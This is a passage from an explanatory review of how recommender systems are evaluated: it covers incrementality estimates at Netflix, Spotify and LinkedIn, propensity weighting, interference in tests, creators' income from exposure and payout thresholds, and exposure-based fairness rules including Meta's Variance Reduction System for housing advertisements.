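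The experiment measured what viewers did instead when titles became less prominent. Suppose a set of titles loses 100 plays because of the change, and viewers replace 30 of them with plays of one other show and 50 with nothing. The *diversion ratios* are then 0.3 to that show and 0.5 to watching nothing. The second ratio matters most for incrementality because it is the share of the lost plays that Netflix loses altogether.

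Eight shifts cannot show what would happen under a completely different recommender, so Zielnicki and colleagues built a model of viewers' choices. For each user and title, the model adds a measure of the user's taste for the title, learned from what they have watched, to a bonus that applies if Netflix recommends it. The bonus depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner, the 25 most prominent places or the 100 most prominent. A higher total means the user is more likely to pick that title on a given day over everything else, including watching nothing. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US users, who could choose from some 7,000 titles.

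Recommendations follow taste, so the model needs cases where recommendations differ for reasons other than taste. Netflix's recommender randomizes some of its choices in order to learn. After accounting for the information available to the recommender, the researchers treated the differences in what similar users saw as chance.

They then checked the model against the experiment by fitting it to users outside the eight groups, simulating each shift and comparing the simulated diversion ratios with the real ones. The correlation was 0.86, and the model explained 73% of the variation.

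In the model, replacing Netflix's recommender with random recommendations would make a user 16% less likely to watch anything on a given day. Showing everyone the most popular titles would lower that chance by 12%, and using a basic version of matrix factorisation, the type of method Netflix used ten years earlier, would lower it by 4%. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would be larger, because users would probably come to trust a worse recommender less. Even so, most viewing would still happen with random recommendations, although 80% of it now starts from a recommendation.

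The study also divides the credit between exposure and good matching. Take a film that 1% of all users would watch without a recommendation and 2% with one. The recommender shows it to users with a stronger taste for it, 4% of whom would watch it without the recommendation and 8% with it. The gap between the users who got the recommendation, at 8%, and average users who did not, at 1%, is 7 points, and it has three parts:

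| Part | What it measures | Points in the example | Share of the gap at Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | How much likelier these users were to watch anyway (4 − 1) | 3 | 51.3% |
| Exposure | What showing the film adds for an average user (2 − 1) | 1 | 6.8% |
| Targeting | What showing it adds for these users beyond that (4 − 1) | 3 | 41.9% |

At Netflix, recommendations cause just under half of the gap, and most of that effect depends on who sees the title. Exposure by itself roughly triples the chance that an average user plays a title, but from a very low base. Targeting adds most for moderately popular titles. Nearly everyone already knows the biggest hits, and the smallest titles may appeal to too few people for the recommender to find those people.

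The split between exposure and targeting depends heavily on the form of the model. In the example, the recommendation doubles the chance of a play for both kinds of user, yet 3 points count as targeting, because doubling 4% adds more than doubling 1%. In the Netflix model, a title's bonus is the same for every user and multiplies the odds of a play by the same factor, so keener users again gain more points unless they are already very likely to watch. This is close to the proportionality that Sato and colleagues questioned. The model cannot distinguish between two equally keen users when one would have searched for the film without the recommendation and the other would never have heard of it. The experiment supports the model's account of how viewers move between titles, but it did not test the split.

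### Predicting the effect for each user

To choose between X and Y for a particular person, a platform needs to predict the effect of recommending each one on that person, or at least on people with the same recorded features. The usual approach is to train one model to predict the outcome for users who saw the recommendation and another for users who did not, then subtract the second prediction from the first. The two models often share most of their network.

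Nobody knows the true effect for any single user, so researchers check such models on groups. They sort users by predicted effect, then compare the outcomes of treated and untreated users at the top of the ranking and further down. If the model is good, the difference is large at the top and small further down. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes such models at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap trained them on experiments that withheld certain types of advertisement, and they predict how much each advertising product reduces each user's engagement. On average, they scored 20% better than a random order on the standard measure of this kind of sorting.

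In August 2026, researchers at Spotify and LinkedIn reported on production systems that act on such predictions. Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues at Spotify (*Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, 2026) wanted to stop using impressions on *always-takers*, people who would have played the content anyway. Spotify already withheld some recommendations at random in its routine experiments. The researchers added a second output to the production model and trained it on these withheld cases, so that the model predicts the chance of a play with and without the recommendation.

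Subtracting one prediction from the other would have been wrong, because Spotify counted plays differently in the two groups. It counted only plays within minutes to hours of showing a recommendation, but any play within two days of withholding one, since people who find an album by themselves take longer. Suppose that 10% of users who see a recommendation play the album within the short window and 15% within two days, while 12% of those who do not see it play it within two days. The recommendation adds 15 − 12, or 3, percentage points, but Spotify's records would give 10 − 12, or −2. The groups also differed in who was in them. Spotify's servers logged a withheld case whenever they would have sent a recommendation, but about 30% of the recommendations they did send had no matching impression recorded by the app.

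Vlontzos and colleagues therefore used two thresholds. The system shows an item only if the predicted chance of a play is high enough with the recommendation and low enough without it. With thresholds of 5% and 20%, film Y would pass and film X would fail, because 28% of users watch X anyway. This rule is cruder than estimating the recommendation's effect. It would reject a film that 60% of users watch when it is recommended and 21% watch otherwise, although the recommendation adds 39 percentage points.

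The researchers tested the rule for two weeks on Spotify's home page, with millions of users. Compared with the same model using only the first threshold, the rule cut impressions by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant, though the 95% confidence interval (−0.86% to +0.21%) includes a loss of just under 1%. Vlontzos and colleagues also conclude that the other 93% of impressions were incremental. The test does not show this, because they set the thresholds partly to reach a target for the number of impressions to cut and did not try withholding the rest.

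LinkedIn applied the idea to marketing in its feed. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how much a campaign would change what each member does. It replaced two models that predicted how likely members were to respond. When the estimate of an effect is uncertain, the system draws a value at random from the plausible range, so that it keeps trying campaigns whose effects are poorly known. An optimisation program then assigns campaigns to members within limits on cost, impressions and messages per person, and the system can also send a member nothing.

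In an eight-week test with members split evenly at random, the new system raised LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value by 7.20% (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 14.09%), so the true gain could be very small. Wei and colleagues report no saving in impressions because they deliberately held impressions and cost at the old system's level. An early test without that control had misled them because the new system sent less marketing, so the difference in total bookings reflected both its lower volume, which counted against it, and the quality of its choices. The final test also changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from predicting effects instead of responses.

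LinkedIn avoided Spotify's problem with counting windows. For every member in the training data, the researchers picked a date and recorded whether marketing reached the member in the next seven days. They counted purchases only after that week, over the same period for members marketing had reached and those it had not. But the logs did not come from a randomised holdback, so the method assumes that the recorded features capture every reason why LinkedIn targeted some members and not others.

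Users who saw an item can easily differ in hidden ways from users who did not. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the advertising company Criteo, argues that ordinary practices introduce these differences. In principle, a platform has recorded all the information its system used to choose what to show. But engineers simplify features, run several models side by side and split the system into modules, so a later model often leaves out information that an earlier one used.

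### Removing an item from the log

When the system records how likely it was to show each item, an analyst can correct for targeting without a separate experiment. Suppose a recommender shows a film to 80% of keen users and 20% of other users, choosing at random within each group:

| Users | Saw the film | Of these, watched | Did not see it | Of these, watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 keen users | 800 | 400 | 200 | 80 |
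| 1,000 other users | 200 | 20 | 800 | 40 |

Being shown the film raised the share of people who watched it by 10 points among keen users (from 40% to 50%) and by 5 points among the others (from 5% to 10%), or 7.5 on average. Comparing everyone who was shown the film with everyone who was not gives 30 points (42% against 12%). This overstates the effect because most of the people who were shown the film were already keen on it.

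Sato and colleagues' estimator divides each view by the probability that the user was shown the film or, for users who were not shown it, by the probability of not being shown it. Among people who were shown the film, the 400 keen viewers count as 400/0.8 = 500 and the 20 others as 20/0.2 = 100, for 600 views out of 2,000, or 30%. Among people who were not shown it, the 80 keen viewers count as 80/0.2 = 400 and the 40 others as 40/0.8 = 50, for 450 out of 2,000, or 22.5%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is the correct effect of the recommendation. This is the same inverse propensity weighting that corrects clicks for position, with the chance that the system shows the item replacing the chance that the user looks at it.

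The weights become very large when the system is almost certain to show an item or almost certain not to, so Sato and colleagues cap them, as researchers do when they correct clicks for position. If the system always shows the film to keen users, the log has no keen users who were not shown it, so weighting cannot estimate what keen users would have done without the recommendation.

The groups rarely come out in exactly the expected proportions. If chance puts too many heavily weighted users in the sample, the weights might add up to 2,200 instead of 2,000, and the estimate would tend to be 10% too high. *Self-normalised* weighting divides by the actual sum of the weights instead of the number of users. This introduces a small bias but usually makes the estimate much less noisy.

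The framework that Guo, Tong and colleagues presented in *Beyond Raw Engagement* in September 2026 uses self-normalised weighting to estimate what Netflix would lose if it removed one item and the recommender put its next-best choice in the gap. The calculation needs no new test, because Netflix's system already varies its choices at random and records the probability of each one. Suppose a film is the system's top choice in 2,000 of 10,000 requests. In these requests, the system shows the film 80% of the time and the runner-up 20% of the time:

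1. To estimate the clicks with the film available, take the 1,600 requests that showed it. They brought 192 clicks, and 192/0.8 = 240.
2. To estimate the clicks without it, take the 400 requests that showed the runner-up. They brought 36 clicks, and 36/0.2 = 180.
3. In the other 8,000 requests, removing the film would not change the top choice, so they cancel out.

Removing the film would therefore reduce clicks by 60 in 10,000 requests. Measured by raw engagement, the film's contribution would have been 192 clicks. When a page has several places, the method repeats the calculation for each one and takes a weighted sum.

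The outcome here is whether the user responds to whatever fills the place, whereas for the incrementality of X and Y it was whether the user watched one particular film. If viewers who miss a film watch another instead, Netflix loses nothing, but the film's maker loses the audience. A low leave-one-out score therefore means that the platform could easily replace the film, but it is a poor measure of what the recommendation was worth to the film's maker.

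Large recommenders also drop most items before the final ranking, and simulating an item's removal through every stage takes a lot of computation. Guo and colleagues instead score an item by multiplying its *irreplaceability*, the estimated gain from showing it in sessions where it was a candidate, by its *universality*, the share of sessions where it was a candidate. A niche documentary that is a candidate in 5% of sessions and adds 4 clicks per 100 of those sessions scores 0.2, the same as a comedy that is a candidate in 80% and adds 0.25 clicks per 100. Netflix can use the two factors to distinguish the documentary, which is valuable to a small audience, from the comedy, which adds little for each of many people.

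Guo and colleagues checked the estimates against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows of titles from the home page. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured loss of engagement. The tests were few and removed rows, so they are weaker evidence about single titles. In simulations that removed single items, the estimates came close to the true loss, but the error grew as the simulated recommender became less accurate.

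### When one user's treatment affects another

All these estimates assume that showing an item to one person does not change what other people choose. Suppose a town has 100 hotel rooms and a booking site tests a new ranking on half of its customers. Those customers book 60 rooms with the help of the new ranking, which leaves 40 for the other half. The test shows a gain of 20 bookings, but if the site gave everyone the new ranking, the town would still have only 100 rooms to sell. Researchers call this effect of one group's recommendations on another group's choices *interference*. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking* warns that in marketplaces, the measured effect of a ranking algorithm can depend on which other algorithms the platform is testing at the same time.

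Films and songs do not sell out, but the groups in a test can still affect each other through shared data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines tests in which both algorithms learn from the responses of both groups. Suppose a new algorithm tries many unfamiliar songs, most of which its users skip, and finds a few excellent ones. The old algorithm learns from the shared data which songs are good and plays them to its own users without first playing them the bad ones. The test then makes the new algorithm look worse than it is. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) raises a related problem for small tests, where the system has learned mostly from users of the algorithm already in production.

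One remedy is to give each group its own users, items and data, but this also leaves each group with a smaller catalogue. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a test in which every group used the same algorithm and differed only in its share of the catalogue and audience. With a smaller catalogue, people engaged less with new and little-known posts. Views of at least one second fell by 4.9%, views of at least ten seconds by 16.7% and completed stories by 19.0%. This suggests that users get worse matches when they have fewer posts to choose from, so a fully separated test measures an algorithm on a worse service than the one it would run on.

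### Caused choices and good choices

An incrementality estimate can show that a recommendation changed what someone did without showing that it left them better off. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much Netflix's recommender benefits viewers, because their model treats every effect of a recommendation as a bonus. A recommendation that tells a viewer about a film they will love could have the same bonus as one that merely makes a dull film easier to click.

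Aridor and colleagues looked for signs of quality in the 60-day test. The improved recommender led people to watch 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day, and to give 0.57% more positive ratings. But the shares of plays that lasted that long and that earned a positive rating both fell slightly, so the average title played was about as good as before or slightly worse. A likely reason is that the recommender caused extra plays of titles that people were only mildly interested in. In the test, the more titles a person had already played, the worse the next match tended to be.

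*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a short-video platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The boost made a randomly chosen group of users more likely to see these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. During the week of the campaign, these users spent 14.75% more time on the platform late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing too little celebrity content to people who enjoyed it, and that the reminders revealed this taste, so the system kept recommending similar videos. Judged by the watch time they caused, the reminders would have ranked among the platform's successes, even though they were meant to get users to sleep.

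## How does exposure become income or audience for the provider?

When a music service shows an album to more listeners, the singer's gain depends on how much attention the album already had, when the extra attention comes and who it comes from. Researchers describe this with a curve that gives the provider's utility for each amount of exposure. The table uses four simple curves with invented prices to show the value of 1,000 more impressions to singers who have already had 0, 9,500 or 100,000. Every impression is in first place, so each counts as one unit of exposure.

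| Shape | Rule | None so far | 9,500 so far | 100,000 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 cent per impression | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Diminishing returns | Total income in dollars is the square root of total impressions | $31.62 | $5.00 | $1.58 |
| Threshold | Nothing for the first 10,000, then 1 cent each | $0 | $5 | $10 |
| Dependent on context | 2 cents each at busy times, 0.2 cents at quiet times | $20 or $2 | $20 or $2 | $20 or $2 |

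The division of exposure that earns providers the most in total depends on how income grows with exposure. Suppose four singers share 20,000 impressions. With diminishing returns, an even split earns them $283 in total, while giving every impression to one singer earns $141. If singers instead earn nothing below a threshold that is higher than 5,000 impressions, an even split earns them nothing, while giving every impression to one singer earns $100.

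Ursu's hotel data fit the proportional curve, at least for small changes. Users who clicked on a hotel booked it about equally often wherever it appeared on the list, so an extra click was worth about the same to the hotel at any position. But a hotel with ten free rooms gains nothing from an eleventh booking, so its curve eventually flattens.

### Payout thresholds

Some platforms set thresholds that providers must meet before they can earn money. As of December 2026, a channel can apply for a share of YouTube's advertising revenue once it has 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the past 12 months or 10 million Shorts views in the past 90 days. If an average view lasts five minutes, 4,000 hours takes 48,000 views. Smaller channels can earn directly from their viewers, for example by selling memberships, once they have 500 subscribers, three uploads in the past 90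 days, and either 3,000 hours of viewing or 3 million Shorts views.

In August 2026, YouTube announced that it will double the viewing threshold for advertising revenue. From 1 February 2027, new applicants will need 8,000 watch hours or 20 million Shorts views, according to Tella's *YouTube Partner Program Requirements in 2026 (and How to Join)*. LiveReacting's *8,000 Watch Hours* (2026) adds that the subscriber requirement and the requirements for earning directly from viewers will stay the same.

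TikTok's Creator Rewards Program required creators to have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days (TikTok, 2024). A guide from the freelance marketplace Toptal lists the same figures. Each video also needs 1,000 views on the For You page, TikTok's main feed of recommendations, according to Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok's Creator Rewards Program*.

A creator below these thresholds can still earn money elsewhere. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a forecast by the market research firm EMARKETER that sponsored content will make up 59% of social media creators' revenue in the United States in 2026, and platform payouts 24.4%. The thresholds therefore apply to only part of a creator's income, and the rest may depend on exposure differently. Some bandit algorithms are designed for a harsher exposure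 threshold, below which a provider leaves the platform.

### Unit income

For income that changes with circumstances, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, use two factors:

income = exposure × unit income.

*Unit income* is the expected income from one unit of exposure for a given item, request and context. The ranking determines the exposure, while unit income depends on factors such as the time, place and state of the market. A provider's total income is exposure times unit income, summed over all the lists in which its item appears.

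News loses value as it ages. Suppose a story earns its publisher 2 cents per impression when it first appears, and that rate halves every six hours. The same 1,000 impressions would earn $20 immediately, $10 after six hours and $1.25 after a day.

The value of an impression to a restaurant depends on both time and place. Suppose 2% of nearby people who see a restaurant at dinner time order from it, but only 0.3% do in mid-afternoon. Two equally good restaurants each get 1,000 impressions a day. The first gets 800 at dinner time and 200 in mid-afternoon, which brings 16.6 orders on average. The second gets 200 at dinner time and 800 in mid-afternoon, which brings 6.4. With equal exposure, the first restaurant gets about 2.6 times as many orders.

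*Fair ranking* gives the further example of job candidates, who benefit only if employers see them before filling the vacancy. It also points out that early exposure can compound. Early clicks raise an item's estimated relevance and so its later rankings, and users may choose an item because others have chosen it. The first 1,000 impressions can therefore be worth more than the sales they bring directly.

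The "non-linear" in the full title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to changes over time. At any one moment, income is proportional to exposure in their formula, so doubling a restaurant's exposure at 7 p.m. doubles its income. The formula can represent diminishing returns or a threshold only if the context includes how much exposure the provider has already had.

Li and colleagues took unit income as given and focused on ranking items so that income matches relevance. They tested their ranking method on histories of unit income built from two commercial logs. The Criteo log gave the value of sales credited to 675 advertising campaigns in each of 62 half-day periods. The YOOCHOOSE online shopping log gave revenue relative to clicks for 50,000 products over 182 days.

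The researchers smoothed these figures, took logarithms to shrink the gap between good and bad periods, and scaled the results to run from 0 to 1. They then assigned the histories arbitrarily to documents from standard search datasets. The ups and downs in the test are therefore realistic, but they do not show what a unit of exposure earns any particular provider. Sales credited to a campaign also include some that would have happened without it, so measuring income per unit of exposure properly would require estimating how many sales the campaign caused.

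### Being seen and being wanted

In one common model of provider utility, every impression is worth the same, whoever sees it. This suits a new brand that wants people to know its name. In another common model, an impression is worth more if the user is more likely to want the item, which suits a shop that earns money only from sales.

Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, combine the two by giving each provider its own values for a look and for a sale:

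expected gain = exposure × (value of a look + relevance × value of a sale).

Relevance here is the chance that a user who looks at an item buys it. Suppose an established brand values each sale at $20 and places no value on a look, while a new brand values each sale at $10 and each look at 50 cents. At a relevance of 2%, 1,000 looks are worth $400 to the established brand and $700 to the new one. If better matching raises relevance to 10%, the same number of looks is worth $2,000 and $1,500. Better matching multiplies the established brand's gain by five but only about doubles the new brand's.

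Tu and colleagues treat the values as known in advance. They suggest a platform could get them from prices and production costs, or from the fee a provider would pay for a look or a sale. Their claim that new brands care more about exposure is plausible, but their simulations do not test it.

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, examined what happens between the two models. They built a prototype recommender for research papers on the preprint server arXiv. The users were authors, and the system estimated each author's interest in a new paper from its similarity to papers the author had already posted. These scores helped to predict which papers the authors later cited. The main analysis assumed that a paper gains as much from a recommendation as the reader does. For the interpolation, Greenwood and colleagues changed the paper's gain to

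gain = Δ × 1 + (1 − Δ) × the reader's interest.

A paper gains only from reaching interested readers when Δ = 0, and only from exposure when Δ = 1. The researchers drew samples of 20 papers and 40 authors, who served as the readers, and recommended one paper to each author. For each value of Δ, they guaranteed every paper a minimum share of the gain it would get if the system recommended it to everyone, then raised that minimum and measured how much the worst-off reader lost.

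Readers lost less under the guarantee when their tastes were diverse than when they were similar, and this held as Δ went from 0 to 1. If readers want different papers, giving each reader a favourite already spreads the exposure, but if they all want the same paper, some have to get one they like less. The guarantee also did not appear to make things worse for readers whose tastes the system did not know, whichever gain it used.

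This experiment tests whether one conclusion about fairness depends on the model of provider utility. It does not show which model is right for authors, because nobody measured what a recommendation was worth to them. The meaning of Δ, the weight on exposure, also depends on the scale of the interest scores. Suppose interest is a click rate of 2% for typical readers and 10% for well-matched ones. At Δ = 0, a well-matched reader is worth five times as much as a typical one. At Δ = 0.1, the values are 0.19 and 0.118, a ratio of only 1.6. A small weight on exposure can therefore remove most of the benefit of good matching.

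### How creators respond to attention

Many people post online without being paid, so attention must have some value to them beyond income. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) estimated how attention affects the amount people post, mainly on Reddit, where most users are anonymous and the platform does not pay them. The data covered more than two billion posts from 2005 to 2022. People whose post reached the top fifth for upvotes, Reddit's version of likes, posted 183% more per day over the following month than people whose post did not. The first 20 upvotes made a large difference, and the next 200 added little by comparison.

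A steady improvement in skill is an unlikely explanation, because the two groups had posted at similar rates beforehand and the increase came suddenly and then faded. In the same analysis of about 9,000 TikTok creators, the increase was 190%. TikTok creators are less anonymous and can earn money from success, so part of that increase may be a response to expected income.

Srinivasan also ran a randomised experiment on Reddit with about 90,000 people. Automated accounts added three or six comments, written by a language model, to some of the participants' posts. Three comments led people to post 15% more over the next week, but six had no effect on average. This was apparently in part because other users disliked the comments in the six-comment group more often and more often accused the accounts of being bots. The experiment supports the idea that attention motivates people, but the evidence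 for diminishing returns comes mostly from the comparison of upvotes.

These results are about effort, but income could follow a different curve. Someone who gets 220 upvotes may be hardly more motivated than someone who gets 20, while a sponsor might pay for every extra viewer.

### When exposure is the payment

If attention makes people produce more, a platform can use exposure as a form of pay. Chen and colleagues worked out how an advertising-funded platform would do this if it maximised its own revenue. Their main assumptions are:

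- Each creator works in one category, such as sport or cooking, and has a fixed ability. Quality equals ability times effort.
- Creators value the total attention they get, whoever it comes from, and effort is costly to them.
- Viewers enjoy quality only in their preferred category. Each unit of attention costs them the same, whether they spend it on content or advertisements, and they cannot skip the parts they dislike.
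- The platform is a monopoly and commits to its rules in advance. It earns a fixed amount per unit of attention to advertisements. It observes quality but not ability or effort.

A simplified example, in which the platform also knows everyone's ability, shows how the first cutoff arises. Let X be a creator's audience, where X = 1 means everyone who prefers the creator's category. Suppose this exposure is worth √X to the creator, who will put in up to that much effort. Quality is then ability × √X. Each viewer in the category gains the quality minus 0.1 for the effort of paying attention. The platform wants these gains to be large because viewers will then put up with more advertisements.

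A creator with ability 0.2 who reaches only 1% of the category makes content of quality 0.02, which is not worth watching. If the whole category watches, quality rises to 0.2 and every viewer gains 0.1. A creator with ability 0.05 can't exceed quality 0.05 even with the whole category watching, so the platform shows their work to nobody. At an ability of 0.1, exposure jumps from nothing to the whole category, a jump that Chen and colleagues call an *attention cliff*. It occurs because creators with tiny audiences make almost no effort, so giving a small audience to those just above the cutoff would waste viewers' attention.

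The platform also shows the work of more able creators to people who do not care for the subject. If the audience of a creator with ability 0.3 grows from 1 to 2.25, quality rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and the original viewers gain a total of 0.15. The extra viewers lose 0.125, so the overall gain is 0.025. An impression can therefore benefit the creator, and indirectly other viewers, even when the person who sees it gets nothing from it.

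The second cutoff appears when the platform can also pay money. Each impression the platform gives a creator is one it cannot sell to an advertiser. Suppose advertisers pay 1 cent per impression. If a further impression is worth 2 cents to a creator, the platform can give a reward worth $100 with 5,000 impressions, which costs it $50 in lost advertising. If the creator already has a large audience and a further impression is worth only half a cent, the same reward takes 20,000 impressions and costs $200, so paying $100 in cash is cheaper. Above the cutoff, the platform holds exposure constant and rewards better work with money. Creators reach this cutoff only after their audience includes everyone in their own category, and there may be no creator able enough to reach it.

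The second cutoff depends on diminishing returns. If the value creators get from exposure does not flatten steadily, the best scheme can alternate between more exposure and more money as creators' ability rises. In the model, a platform also pays more in cash and makes fewer mismatched recommendations when its advertising becomes more profitable.

Chen and colleagues did not fit the model to data. They see a resemblance to the payment programmes of YouTube and TikTok, but the match is loose. YouTube shares advertising revenue with its partners, so their pay tends to grow with their exposure, whereas the model's top creators get more money for the same exposure. The first cutoff is also sharper than it could be in practice. The model's platform knows the quality of each piece of content without testing it, but a real platform has to show a new video to some viewers to find out how good it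 is.

In Srinivasan's own theoretical model, by contrast, the platform should show some bad posts if the first few units of attention motivate people strongly enough. The policies differ because the models explain quality differently. In Srinivasan's, chance decides whether a post is good, so attention to a bad post may encourage someone whose next post is good. In the model by Chen and colleagues, quality depends on ability and effort, and a creator of low ability will not improve enough to justify the attention. In both models, a platform maximising its own revenue gives some creators less exposure than would be best for society or viewers, though Chen and colleagues prove this only under additional conditions.

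Paying for attention can also change what people make. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned writers at a Kenyan news outlet to be paid either a fixed amount per article or by the click. Pay-per-click raised daily page views by 107% but cut the number of articles published by 74%, and the writers moved from local news towards attention-grabbing politics. They earned more per article but less overall, while the outlet's wage bill fell and its profits rose.

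### Experiments on providers

A platform could directly estimate how income changes with exposure by giving randomly chosen providers more exposure and tracking their earnings. However, providers compete for the same places, so boosting some reduces exposure for the others. Suppose two equal groups of creators each get 500 of 1,000 daily impressions. The platform boosts the first group, which rises to 700 while the second falls to 300. Comparing the groups suggests that the boost adds 400 impressions. But if the platform boosted everyone, each group would get 500 again and the gain would be zero.

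One way to avoid this is a fully separated test, which splits both creators and viewers into separate worlds. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) treats this as the benchmark for removing interference, but explains that platforms rarely use it for routine tests because they run hundreds at once, and each would have to split the market again. Ten such tests would create 1,024 worlds, so a platform with a billion users would have fewer than a million in each.

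Platforms often randomise only the creators and accept some interference. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* uses neural networks to model how the recommender chooses between competing items, and so estimate what would happen if every creator got the treatment. Platforms can also use cluster randomisation, which assigns groups of close competitors to the same condition. If all the hotels in one town get the boost and all those in another do not, few unboosted hotels lose customers to a boosted rival. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) cites a study that used this method to measure the effect of prices on Airbnb. The method works less well for creators, because a cooking video and a football video can compete for the same viewer's time.

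## When is exposure alone enough to judge fairness?

Two restaurants with the same exposure can get very different numbers of orders, so an even split of exposure does not guarantee an even split of gains. Most rules for fair recommendation are still based on exposure. These rules are the right ones in some situations, and they are easier to apply because the platform sets exposure itself and often never learns what a provider earned.

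### Rules for dividing exposure

The simplest rule is *equal exposure* between groups, which Singh and Joachims call demographic parity:

average exposure of group A = average exposure of group B.

For the six software applicants, this rule would give the men and the women an average of 0.55 units each and reduce employers' utility very little, because the applicants are nearly equally relevant. But the rule does not depend on relevance. When Singh and Joachims change the women's relevance to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and leave the men's near 0.8, the rule still requires an average of 0.55 for each group, and employers' utility falls by about 22%.

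The second rule makes exposure proportional to merit:

exposure of A / merit of A = exposure of B / merit of B.

The designer has to choose a *merit function*, which turns an item's quality into the share of exposure it deserves. Singh and Joachims use the group's average relevance, which is 0.79 for the men and 0.76 for the women. The men should then average 0.56 units of exposure and the women 0.54. Sorting by relevance instead gives the men 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of merit as the women.

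Biega and colleagues apply the same idea to individuals and add up attention and relevance over many rankings. Suppose first place on a list of two gets 80% of the attention, and one candidate has 60% of the total relevance. To get 60% of the attention, that candidate should come first in two rankings out of three, because 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%. Exact proportionality is not always possible. A candidate with 90% of the relevance would get only 80% of the attention even by coming first every time.

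Diaz and colleagues require equally relevant items to get equal expected exposure for each request. They object to adding up attention across different requests. If a plumber got too little attention from people looking for plumbers, a system could then make up for it by showing the plumber in searches for electricians.

Diaz and colleagues first work out the exposure each item would get if a system drew at random from all the best lists. They then score a system by adding up the squared differences between these targets and the exposure the items actually get. A list that never changes scores badly because equally relevant items get unequal exposure. Shuffling all the items at random also scores badly because it gives too much exposure to irrelevant items.

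### When being seen is itself the benefit or the harm

A person who never hears about a vacant flat cannot apply for it, whatever the landlord would have decided. Exposure to notices of homes and jobs is therefore a benefit in its own right. Here the users need a fair share of exposure, so the rules above apply with the roles swapped, and fairness depends on how much exposure each group of users gets to an item.

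*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) defines six measures of exposure fairness. Each pairs single users, groups of users or all users with either single items or groups of items. The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two men and two women should each see a well-paid job half the time. If one man and one woman see it 60% of the time and the other two see it 40% of the time, each person is 10 points off target, but men and women both average 50%. If both men see it 60% of the time and both women 40%, each person is still 10 points off, but the errors all disadvantage women. A measure based only on individual users gives the two systems the same score.

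Wu and colleagues distinguish two types of harm. *Allocative harm* withholds an opportunity, for example when a job site mostly shows women low-paid jobs. *Representational harm* reinforces a stereotype, for example when searches for names common among Black Americans bring up advertisements for arrest records.

Results can cause representational harm even when nobody clicks on them. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) describes research which found that image searches for occupations showed fewer women than official US labour statistics would predict. When the researchers changed the share of women in the results, people's beliefs about the real share tended to move the same way. People also rated results higher when they matched the stereotype, so a platform that judged these results by user satisfaction would have scored the harmful ones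 higher.

Even when exposure alone is enough to judge fairness, somebody has to choose the target share. A search for "CEO" could aim to give women a share of exposure equal to their actual share of chief executives, as Singh and Joachims suggest, or half of it.

The strongest objection is that counting impressions can overstate notice, since someone who sees an advertisement for a flat a hundred times has learned about only one flat. If notice is the benefit, a fairness rule should count the people reached and ensure that their number does not fall, but the best-known attempt to apply an exposure rule to a large platform did neither.

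### Housing advertisements on Facebook

On Facebook and Meta's other platforms, an advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see the advertisement. Researchers test the second step with *paired advertisements*, which run at the same time with the same budget and the same demographically balanced audience. Any difference in who sees them therefore comes from the platform and not from the advertiser's targeting. Such audits found differences by sex and race. According to Pitoura and colleagues, a study led by the University of Southern California found that Facebook was more likely to show a job advertisement to the sex that already dominated that type of work.

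In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled within a week. The Justice Department described the suit as its first case on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's case summary, the penalty was $115,054, the maximum at the time. Meta also agreed to build the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS), which it later extended voluntarily to advertisements for jobs and credit.

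The system compares two groups. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is everyone who saw this advertisement. For each, Meta calculates the share of impressions that went to each sex and each estimated race or ethnicity. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

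If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 40% of an advertisement's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. To match the eligible audience, 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men. The eligible shares are based on all the advertisements that people saw in the past month, so people who see more advertisements count more. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible but the women see twice as many advertisements, the target is two-thirds women.

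Meta does not record its users' race and estimates it from surnames and postcodes. While an advertisement runs, the system checks the variance and adjusts the bids Meta places for the advertiser, so that the advertisement wins more auctions for users in the group that has seen too little of it.

The settlement did not require every advertisement to meet the target. The Justice Department and Meta agreed in January 2023 on the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consultancy that Meta proposed as reviewer and the government accepted, gives these results for May to August 2024. They cover advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

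| Group | Variance at most | Required share of advertisements | Achieved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
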